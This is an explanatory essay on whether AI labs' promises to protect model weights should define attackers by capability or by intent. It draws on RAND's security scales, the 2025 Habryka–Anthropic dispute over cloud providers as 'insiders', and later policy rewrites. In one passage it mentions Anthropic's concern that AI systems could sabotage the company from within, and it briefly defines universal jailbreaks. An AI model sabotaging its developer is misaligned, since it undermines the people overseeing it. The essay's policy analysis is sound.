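# Should AI security commitments model adversaries by what they can do or by what they want?

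## Capability, intent and access: the parts of a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgement of which actors might attack something, how, and how likely they are to do so. Intelligence services have written them about foreign armies since at least the 1920s. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems now need them too, because several have publicly promised to protect their models from theft by certain kinds of attacker. Such a promise can define attackers by what they can do, what they seem to want, or both. The choice hardly matters for a hostile spy agency, which is both able and willing to steal a model, but it matters a great deal for a company that is on good terms with the developer and already has the model running on its own machines.

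### Model weights and the promises to protect them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the *model weights*. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers over and over until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

The American research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protecting a model's weights should take priority over protecting its training data or code, because the weights combine the results of all the expensive work in one place. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into,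 which RAND thought an attacker might work out from the weights themselves.

Theft also ends the developer's control. A developer that offers its model over the internet can watch how customers use it, refuse some requests and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall that copy. RAND noted that by 2024 developers had already lost control of at least one leading model, and arguably a second.

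Another way to profit from a lab's work is distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies say AI companies based in China are doing this to American models. That is good evidence of demand for what the models can do, but not that anyone has tried to steal the weights. Thieves can also steal research methods, though these take further research to use, while stolen weights work at once. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, point out that a stolen method can help with many later models, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

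In December 2026, EconoTimes, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), relayed a Financial Times story about security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported the conclusion that neither lab has enough protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other states.

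A *security commitment* is a company's published promise to protect its models against stated kinds of attacker. These promises often appear in longer safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published that December. RAND describes these policies as matching a model's abilities and risks to safety requirements, including security requirements, that the company commits to meet. An attacker is *in scope* if the commitment covers it and *out of scope* if the commitment expressly excludes it.

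A threat assessment leaves some adversaries out because defence is expensive and restricts freedom, and both burdens rise steeply with the strength of the attacker. *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, a 2012 article by Lin, compares a family in the inner city, which fits dead-bolt locks and an alarm, with a family in the country that may not lock its doors at all. The two families differ in their understanding of the threat. For an AI lab, the necessary precautions can be drastic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research methods from a leading state's operations will require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

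### What to ask about an attacker

Lin writes that, in principle, a threat assessment covers the damage a successful attack would do, how feasible success is for particular adversaries, and how likely those adversaries are to try. The damage depends largely on what there is to steal. The other two parts concern the attacker and correspond roughly to capability and intent.

*Capability* is what an actor could do with its skills, money, tools and time. For attacks on AI labs the most developed measure is RAND's scale of *operational capacity*, which runs from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

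| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Head start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
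| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Standard operations of leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

A matching scale of *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, describes the protection that would probably stop operations with the same number. A lab at SL3 can expect to hold off a criminal syndicate but not a leading intelligence service, even one doing routine work.

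*Intent* is what an actor wants to do and is willing to risk doing. With model weights, it helps to distinguish *intent to take*, which is wanting to obtain the weights, from *intent to misuse*, which is wanting to cause catastrophic harm with them. A commercial rival might well want the weights but be horrified by the idea of using them to cause such harm.

RAND's scale mainly measures capability, but it also reflects some intent. Its levels grade operations, so one state can appear at two of them. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities, so which level a lab faces depends on how badly the state wants the weights. Willingness also affects the scores RAND collected from experts on how feasible each method of attack was, because the experts had to consider both whether the attacker could carry out the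 attack and whether it would go ahead, given the costs and risks.

*Access* is the physical, digital or contractual standing an actor already has inside or next to the system. RAND treats it as one ingredient of operational capacity, and the OC3 row shows that it can substitute for skill and money. An *insider*, a person with authorised access who might abuse it, has far less money and expertise than a ten-person criminal team, but RAND groups the two together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Access is still worth keeping separate from capability because the lab grants much of it, through a job or a contract, and can know about it and change its terms, whereas attackers build their own capability.

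### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intent into a single line, in a paper called "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma":

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Analysts were assessing threats by capability and intent before Singer put the two into a memorable equation. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) traces the practice through declassified American, British and Australian intelligence papers and finds it in British assessments as early as 1928. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper on the Soviet Union that went to President Truman, set Soviet intentions and capabilities beside American ones. The US National Security Act also defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments and other foreign actors. Analysts used the two factors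 as a framework for thinking, and Vandepeer does not suggest that they literally multiplied them. Most of the writers he covers had war and violence in mind, but he thinks the model could also apply to espionage, which includes stealing weights.

Multiplying capability by intent means that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero," as the political scientist Richard Betts puts it in a line Vandepeer quotes.

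Suppose a lab scores four actors from 0 to 10 on each factor, counting only intent to take the weights, and decides to defend against any actor whose scores multiply to 10 or more. The numbers are invented.

| Actor | Capability | Intent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intelligence service | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Criminal hacking group | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Hobbyist hacker | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Friendly cloud company | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

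The intelligence service and the criminals are in scope. The cloud company ranks last, below the hobbyist, although nobody on the list is more capable. Without the intent column, the cloud company ties with the intelligence service at 9, and the lab has no grounds for treating the friendly company differently from the hostile service.

The example also shows how much hangs on that 0.2. If the true figure is 2, still a low score, the product rises to 18 and the cloud company is in scope. A mistake of a full point about its capability, 10 instead of 9, would have moved the product only from 1.8 to 2. In general, an error in the intent score changes the product by the size of the error times the capability score, so a misjudgement of intent does the most damage where the actor is strongest. (Whether it makes sense to multiply scores like these at all is a dispute of its own.)

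The formula has no term for access. Vandepeer found that later writers often add "opportunity" or "vulnerability" to the original two factors, and he likens the model to the "means, motive and opportunity" of police work, though detectives mostly apply theirs to crimes that have already happened. Access is close to opportunity. The table above doesn't score it separately, so the cloud company's 9 covers both the skill of its engineers and the fact that the weights are already on its machines.

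### Why the two are not equally easy to estimate

Planners usually consider estimates of capability more reliable than estimates of intent. Armies take years to build and are hard to hide. Lin notes that an analyst can, in principle, count tanks as they leave the assembly line and watch military units on exercise. Physical limits also narrow the estimate, since no plausible enemy tank will cross rough country at a hundred miles an hour. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that he finally knew from satellite photographs how many missiles the other side had, and that earlier American guesses "were way off".

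An adversary's intent is known only to a few people, who may have good reason to conceal it and can change their minds much faster than they can build a missile force. Analysts have to infer it from speeches, captured or published documents, intercepted messages and agents' reports. Lin therefore describes judgements of intent as generally more uncertain and tentative than judgements of capability, especially when the capability takes a long time to build. The Pentagon official Hriar Cabayan observed in 2011 that nearly everyone in the field thinks intent is essential, yet no coherent body of research addresses it. Cabayan was writing in the foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet*, a collection of essays on gauging intent edited by Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna.

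The usual view needs a qualification for hacking, even before we compare it with the historical record. Attack software is free to copy, so the number of copies is a poor measure of capability, and its owner can improve it overnight. Lin's example is the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A faulty random-number generator slowed its spread, and nobody could have discovered the defect without reading the code. Counting hackers is not much better, because the potency of an attack depends far more on the best few operators than on the size of the team. A lab estimating a foreign service's capability therefore has less evidence to work from than a general who can count an enemy's tanks.

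### Partners who are already inside

A *privileged partner* is an outside organisation whose role gives it access to a lab's systems or information. The clearest case is a *compute provider*, a company whose data centres run the lab's models. Large investors can also be privileged partners. Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers of its computing power. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at model weights covers such partners, since it includes vendors with access to information, the services and equipment that a lab uses, and "organizationally approved access".

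A compute provider's capability is the easy part to estimate. The provider employs many skilled engineers and has access by contract. It also avoids one of the few natural obstacles to weight theft, the size of the weights. RAND counted size as a help to the defender, because weights can run to terabytes and a copy that large is easier to notice when it leaves. A compute provider already has the weights in its building, so it does not need to send them anywhere.

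The partner ranks near the top of any list of attackers on capability and access, but near the bottom on intent, because the lab chose to work with it and both sides presume good faith. A commitment that names attackers by capability puts the partner in scope, so the lab has to protect its weights from the owner of the machines they run on. A commitment that names attackers by intent can leave the partner out, but then the protection depends on the presumption of good faith (the 0.2 in the table). People already dispute whether Anthropic's promise covers its cloud providers.

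Presuming a partner's good faith also leaves some threats unaddressed. It is easy to believe that a large cloud company has no wish to cause a catastrophe, but harder to believe that nobody there would like to see how a competitor's model works if the company builds models of its own. It may also be unclear who is behind an attack. Lin imagines one that investigators trace to computers in a foreign country, and lists five explanations that the technical evidence may not be able to tell apart: the government ordered it, low-level officials acted without approval, private citizens did it on their own, outsiders had taken over the machines, or the government had hired criminals. An attack from a partner's data centre raises a similar problem. Even if the partner's leaders acted in good faith and did not order it, an employee may have acted alone (whether a partner's staff count as the lab's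 insiders is itself disputed), or a foreign intelligence service may have broken into the partner first.

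## The dispute over Anthropic's promise and its cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitment. He said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centres, that a senior executive at any of them could order a team to copy the weights, and that Anthropic had promised to be safe from such teams. He did not allege that anyone had stolen anything. Two Anthropic employees replied, and much of the argument was about the meaning of the word "insider".

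### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

The promise appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. A model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 protections to some of its models in May 2025.

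For those models Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it could not meet the standard and no stopgap would do, it was to delete the weights. It then listed the attackers it had in mind:

| Group | Status | What picks the group out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) | In scope | Motive |
| Terrorist organisations | In scope | Motive |
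| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups | In scope | Motive |
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope | Motive |
| Internal employees | In scope, with exceptions | Access |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, non-targeted techniques | In scope | Sponsor and technique |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope | Sponsor and choice of target |
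| About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing, able to build new kinds of attack on flaws that the software's maker does not know about | Out of scope | Capability |

The list sorts attackers partly by motive and partly by skill, and Anthropic gave no rule for a group that fits two entries. For example, a corporate espionage team with the resources of a small state is in scope because of its motive but may be out of scope because of its skill.

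Anthropic gave a different reason for the two exclusions. It expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". In other words, groups that strong can already do terrible things without Claude, Anthropic's model. That is a reason to worry less about what they would do with stolen weights, but it doesn't affect whether they could steal the weights or would want to.

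Anthropic also agreed to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so moving the weights to a cloud company's data centre did not release it from the promise.

Anthropic listed the exceptions for employees in a footnote. It promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from an insider without even temporary access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated insider risk", meaning risk from an insider who has lasting access to those systems or can request access for a limited time. It also excluded insiders whom a state has compromised. The distinction between "basic" and "sophisticated" depends on access alone, so a junior technician with lasting access to those systems counts as a sophisticated insider regardless of skill.

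This exclusion was new. In version 2.1, in force for only six weeks, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's website called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but it meant the promise no longer covered the people best placed to copy the weights.

In the changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangerous abilities. With weapons, it mainly feared that large numbers of users would get an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, was a likelier route to that than theft. It also didn't think the few employees able to steal a model changed the risk much. With automated research, it mainly feared that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which generally requires no theft. Anthropic wrote "employees"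 here and did not mention anyone at a partner company.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and it did not exempt the teams of companies that host its weights.
2. Amazon and Google offer Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Copies of weights that need ASL-3 protection must therefore sit in a large number of these companies' data centres.
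3. These are probably ordinary data centres. Anthropic is unlikely to have its own cameras there, or access logs that the owner cannot falsify.
4. If a senior executive ordered the extraction of the weights, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access. It could make small changes to the logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing.
5. With that access, a competent team could get the weights out of a running machine without much difficulty. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what it would take to make this close to impossible, and most of those measures were not standard practice in data centres.

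The second step is a fair inference from public information about where customers can use Claude. The later steps rest on Habryka's general knowledge of computer security rather than an inspection of the sites, which explains the "probably" in the title. Habryka went further in a postscript, guessing that weaker security at Microsoft might let in a wider set of attackers, but stressed having little confidence in this.

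Habryka also considered whether the cloud companies might be among the ten or so highly capable non-state actors that Anthropic had excluded. One answer was that the attack would need neither a state's backing nor unknown software flaws. This answer is weak because Anthropic defined the exclusion by an actor's capabilities, not by what a particular attack requires, and an actor with state-level resources qualified even without state backing. Habryka's better answer was that if Amazon and Google count as that capable, it is hard to see how the list could stop at about ten. Neither Anthropic employee relied on this exclusion in reply.

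### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, denied that the company had broken its promise. He wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. He would have agreed that Anthropic was in violation if it had made exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

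Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's backing, and accepted that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton's brief follow-up said instead that Anthropic had dealt with the concern in May by excluding sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, publicly gave the same answer, that the threat Habryka described was out of scope.

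Both replies can be true, because Anthropic could apply one standard everywhere and that standard could leave out sophisticated insiders. But a reader reassured by Clinton's first reply would think Anthropic had protected its weights from Amazon, when by Karnofsky's account it had never promised to.

By this stage the participants were arguing about what the text covered, whether a provider could take the weights, and whether any provider would try. How much each question matters depends on the kind of promise. A lab that promises to withstand everyone with a given capability has broken its promise if even one such actor could succeed, however unlikely an attempt is. If the lab promises protection only from likely attackers, the promise covers a provider only if that provider is likely to try. Anthropic's mixed list could be read as either kind of promise.

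### Whether a partner's staff are insiders

Karnofsky's answer works only if people at a compute provider count as insiders. He cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that seemed to support this, and argued that the category is natural. People with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, he wrote, and extra protection against them has limited benefit because the company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

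Habryka thought "insiders" clearly meant "employees or at most contractors of Anthropic". Habryka had discussed the wording with five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found Karnofsky's reading natural. Habryka estimated that this reading made 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while Habryka and the people consulted had expected 50 to 100. Absurdly, it would also let Anthropic send its unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing companies, with a request not to use them, and still keep its promise.

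The text supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", so it limits that entry in the list, not the separate one for corporate espionage teams. The changelog's reason for the exclusion was that few employees could steal a model, and that reason is weaker if the group is 20 to 60 times larger. RAND's report on model weights, which Anthropic names as guidance for the ASL-3 standard, offers less firm support. A reader of the thread searched the report and found that RAND almost always means employees when it discusses insider threats, but one passage gives company employees only as an example.

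Where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic's rule was to follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, and to aim to clarify the wording in the next update. If "insider" was ambiguous, Anthropic had therefore reserved the right to settle its meaning. Habryka struggled to call Karnofsky's reading an "ambiguity" instead of simply "wrong", but conceded that the case was not entirely clear-cut and put the chance that a neutral third party would agree with the narrower reading at about 75 per cent. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, but accepted that his own reading might be the idiosyncratic one and said that he would push for clearer wording.

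Karnofsky then said he doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that this was the wrong test, because the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and a data-centre worker can have that without permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

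He later said that he regarded a partner's employees as in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls, and the decision was not his to make. He added that leaving an attacker out of scope did not mean Anthropic would dismiss a theft by that attacker.

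Habryka and Karnofsky now agreed on what the promise meant for ordinary data-centre workers and disagreed only about whether Anthropic was keeping it. On Karnofsky's reading, the promise still left out anyone at a partner with authorised access, and nobody said who those people were. Habryka wondered whether they included Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory. Hassabis's lab competes with Anthropic, so it would be odd to call him an Anthropic insider.

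### Whether a provider could take the weights

Karnofsky guessed, though he was not personally confident, that people who could log in to the same machines but had no authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult to extract them. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can reach a customer's data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper implied that data centres had not yet solved the problem.

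None of this evidence is strong. A paper on what full protection would require does not show what any particular site lacks, and a design that stops a lone administrator may not stop a team whose employer controls the building. Clinton was better placed than the others to know, but could not discuss it. Habryka accepted that any security commitment faces this difficulty, because details that let outsiders check the promise can also help attackers.

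### Whether a provider would try

Karnofsky did not think that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would be likely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of this kind of work at about 50 per cent. He guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If an attempt requires a capable team, these figures imply that the chance is about 12 per cent if such a team exists.

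Both numbers are guesses, though Habryka sketched on Twitter how the expected gain might outweigh the risk. Habryka cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as an example of a large company committing a fraud that looked reckless once it came out, but agreed that a theft by a cloud company was not particularly likely.

Habryka, however, argued that the low probability of an attack did not excuse Anthropic, because it had promised to withstand certain classes of attacker, not just those with a strong motive. He also argued that if motive did matter, large technology companies with their own AI models had more reason than most to want the weights, so it would be strange to exclude them from a promise about corporate espionage.

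Karnofsky's deeper reason for excluding the providers concerned misuse. At the level of ability that ASL-3 addressed, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think that theft by a cloud company would add appreciably to that danger. This judgement about intent is plausible, but it applies equally well to other corporate spies, who have no wish to build weapons either, and Anthropic put corporate espionage teams in scope. It could not consistently promise protection from those teams while leaving out the companies with the best access on the ground that their motives were only commercial.

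Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed less about policy than about wording. Habryka did not consider Anthropic's behaviour especially reckless, and called it "a fine call to make" not to defend against major American competitors, provided that the policy was explicit about this. Habryka cared whether the policy meant anything, and most wanted an explicit exemption for major compute providers. The second choice was to replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky doubted that a policy should contain this much specific detail, because it is hard to know in advance which threats and protections will matter.

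### Version 3

The next version of the policy was closer to Karnofsky's lesson than to Habryka's remedies. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that under the earlier versions Anthropic set out the protections each level of capability required and committed to pause if it could not put them in place. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite: it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone, as RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" suggested. Anthropic did not mention the dispute over cloud providers.

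Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It has also stopped listing required controls for future capability levels. The company calls such lists "overly rigid" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which actors the argument should address.

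If a model could help non-experts make known chemical or biological weapons, for example, version 3.4 recommends a "strong argument" that the model will not make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. If AI could take over or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, the argument should also cover groups backed by leading states (though not rivals under a credible safety regime) and "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at RAND's SL4.

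The policy no longer lists corporate espionage teams. The new arguments are also about catastrophe, while the old promise was about theft. If a cloud company copied the weights to learn how a competitor's model works, such copying would violate a promise to stop corporate spies, but it would not by itself refute an argument that no catastrophe will follow. In the terms of the Karnofsky exchange, the policy has moved from attackers' intent to take the weights towards their intent to misuse them.

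The rewrite makes it harder to hold Anthropic to its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the move from version 2.2 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Critics can at least examine an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for instance, sets out the company's case about misaligned models as numbered claims, including one that its threat modelling is sufficient. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether such a case is good enough, and the policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances.

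Anthropic also has not settled who counts as an insider. It had aimed to clear up ambiguities in its next update, but that update dropped the disputed footnote without defining the word. The 2025 list of attackers still matters because Anthropic says in version 3.4 it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it designed with those attackers in mind.

The word "insiders" now matters at a higher level too. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build rather than on what current models had shown. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends an argument covering "other insiders" with the highest levels of access, and version 3.4 leaves open whether they include anyone at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

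## The case for planning against what an adversary can do

On the capability view, a lab should choose a strength of attack and promise to withstand anyone who can mount it, whatever their motives or relationship with the lab. If Amazon can carry out such an attack, the lab must defend against Amazon, and nobody has to decide whether Amazon's engineers are "insiders".

People who hold this view think a judgement of good faith, even a correct one, is a weak basis for a defence, whether or not they suspect their partners. The lab can't test such a judgement, and it can go out of date before the lab has time to respond. It also leaves out anyone else who might get hold of the partner's access.

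### Defences take years to build

The problem of time is clearest at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protections that a lab must start on years ahead. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs, data-centre companies and government security specialists. To reach SL5, a lab would need windowless, shielded rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, a system for vetting and monitoring staff, and chips that protect a model even from someone who controls the computer around them. Chipmakers take years to develop such chip features, so a lab has to ask for them while the chip is still being planned.

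A lab cannot add any of this at short notice. The task force therefore wants labs to start now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

A partner can turn hostile much faster than that. It might get a new chief executive, lose a contract or decide to build a competing model. If a lab waits for signs of hostility before it starts building defences, it is exposed for the time they take to build, minus the warning it gets. Suppose they take three years and the lab has six months' warning (both figures are invented). The lab is then exposed for two and a half years. If it had already done all but the last six months of work, it would not be exposed at all.

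In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, applies the argument to the United States as a whole. Nevo writes that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. The task force's dates may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation by itself. On the shorter estimate, that would happen before 2028.

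The argument supports preparing early, but it does not show that a lab should turn on every protection. Thiergart and colleagues treat these as separate decisions and leave each lab to decide which models are capable enough to need SL5. The argument is also weaker for partners than for foreign spies, because a lab controls some of a partner's access and can stop sending it new models. But the lab cannot recall a copy the partner has already taken, and it cannot leave quickly if it depends on the partner's computers.

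### Access can change hands

Even a trustworthy cloud company may employ a spy or lose an administrator's password to a hacker. The spy or hacker can then use the company's access for their own purposes.

Singer's formula, capability multiplied by intent, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose, as before, that a friendly cloud company scores 1.8 (9 × 0.2) and a criminal group scores 30 (5 × 6). If the criminals break into the cloud company and gain all its capabilities, their score rises to 54 (9 × 6). A lab that assesses actors one at a time will miss this higher score.

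RAND says that a lab at SL3 must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. It adds that protections against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as insiders or take over an employee's devices.

The 54 is an upper limit, though. A thief with one administrator's password gets that administrator's access, but not the power to redirect machines, alter the logs or call in a team of engineers. The argument therefore gives a lab good reason to defend against any single account or employee at a partner, but less reason to defend against the whole company acting on an executive's orders, which was the case Habryka raised. Outsiders can rarely capture a whole company, although a government might come close by compelling it to help. RAND's analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign country stealing in secret, and RAND warns that labs will have a significantly harder time where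 intelligence services operate against targets in their own country.

### An enemy who already has the codebook

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker will get almost everything. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. The famous second one is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. By the system, Kerckhoffs meant the tables, codebooks and devices. Only the key had to stay secret, and the third requirement was that users could remember it and change it at will.

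Kerckhoffs's reason applies well to partners. He wrote that even if clerks and junior staff were honest, a secret system held by too many people could be exposed in any engagement in which one of its holders took part. He gave the example of a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his side retake two towns. An army that follows Kerckhoffs's rule assumes that the enemy has a copy of the codebook, so it does not have to work out which clerk might sell it or which officer might lose it.

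Model weights do not fit this scheme neatly. Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people often forget that the key must be replaceable. An army that loses a key can choose a new one, but a lab that loses its weights cannot make them secret again. The lab can encrypt the stored file and guard a short key, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a compute provider owns the computer. *Confidential computing* is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading the weights, using hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing. RAND includes it at SL4, "when available".

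A century after Kerckhoffs, computer scientists made a similar assumption about networks. Dolev and Yao (1983) imagined an attacker who can obtain any message on the network and, as a legitimate user, start a conversation with anyone. In the version that became standard, described in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, every message between honest users passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it.

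Such an attacker can do a lot of damage without breaking any codes. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that only Bob can unlock, with her name on the outside. Bob's computer confirms receipt by locking the same message for whoever is named on the outside and sending it back. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with the attacker's own and passes it on. Bob's computer unlocks the message, relocks it for the attacker and sends it back, so the attacker can read it.

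To find flaws like this, a designer asks whether any sequence of moves open to the attacker would reveal the message. The designer does not need to know who the attacker is or why they want the message. Because the moves are on a fixed list, the question has a precise answer, and Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had already been looking for efficient algorithms to find it.

A compute provider resembles the Dolev-Yao attacker more closely than most real adversaries do, since it is a legitimate party and everything passes through its machines. But cryptographers can assume the worst because the same mathematics protects a message from an amateur and from a spy agency, often with little extra effort. A lab has to pay for guards, buildings and vetting, and it must spend more to stop a stronger attacker. So the success of worst-case assumptions in cryptography is only modest evidence that they suit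 a lab.

### Capabilities-based planning

Armies do have to pay for guards and buildings, so military planning is a closer comparison. The US Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a move from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning, which would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where a war might occur. The department reasoned that it could not know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but could anticipate what weapons and methods an enemy might use.

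*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), by the RAND analyst Paul Davis, explained what was wrong with designing American forces around one or two hypothetical wars specified in detail, as planners had done for nearly four decades. This shortcut worked reasonably well during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces built to fight it could do many other things. In the 1990s planners substituted wars with Iraq and North Korea, and assumed larger enemy forces than either country seemed likely to have.

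Davis wanted planners to begin with a wide range of possible conflicts and pick out the tasks that would be hard in many of them. One such task is stopping an invading army within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defender's aircraft, communications and intelligence have to work almost from the first day. Without needing to know who the enemy will be, the planner then tests different forces against the task while varying the warning time, the terrain and the enemy's strength, and chooses among them within a budget.

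Goss (2005), in *Building a Contingency Menu*, applied the method to terrorism by replacing "who is the threat?" with "what could the threat do?" He cited the Pentagon's dictionary, which defined a capability as the ability to carry out a course of action, whether or not anyone intends to. Goss thought that planners who planned around a known enemy were open to deception and, without good intelligence, tended to assume the enemy thought as they did.

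Davis thought planners still had to consider threats. He called the contrast between capabilities-based and threat-based planning a "red herring", since nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year insuring against the abstract possibility of some threat somewhere. In his view, the mistake had been to depend on one or two scenarios, and the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) makes the same point. Whether capabilities-based planning improved matters is disputed, and USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) criticizes the 2001 review for "false clarity".

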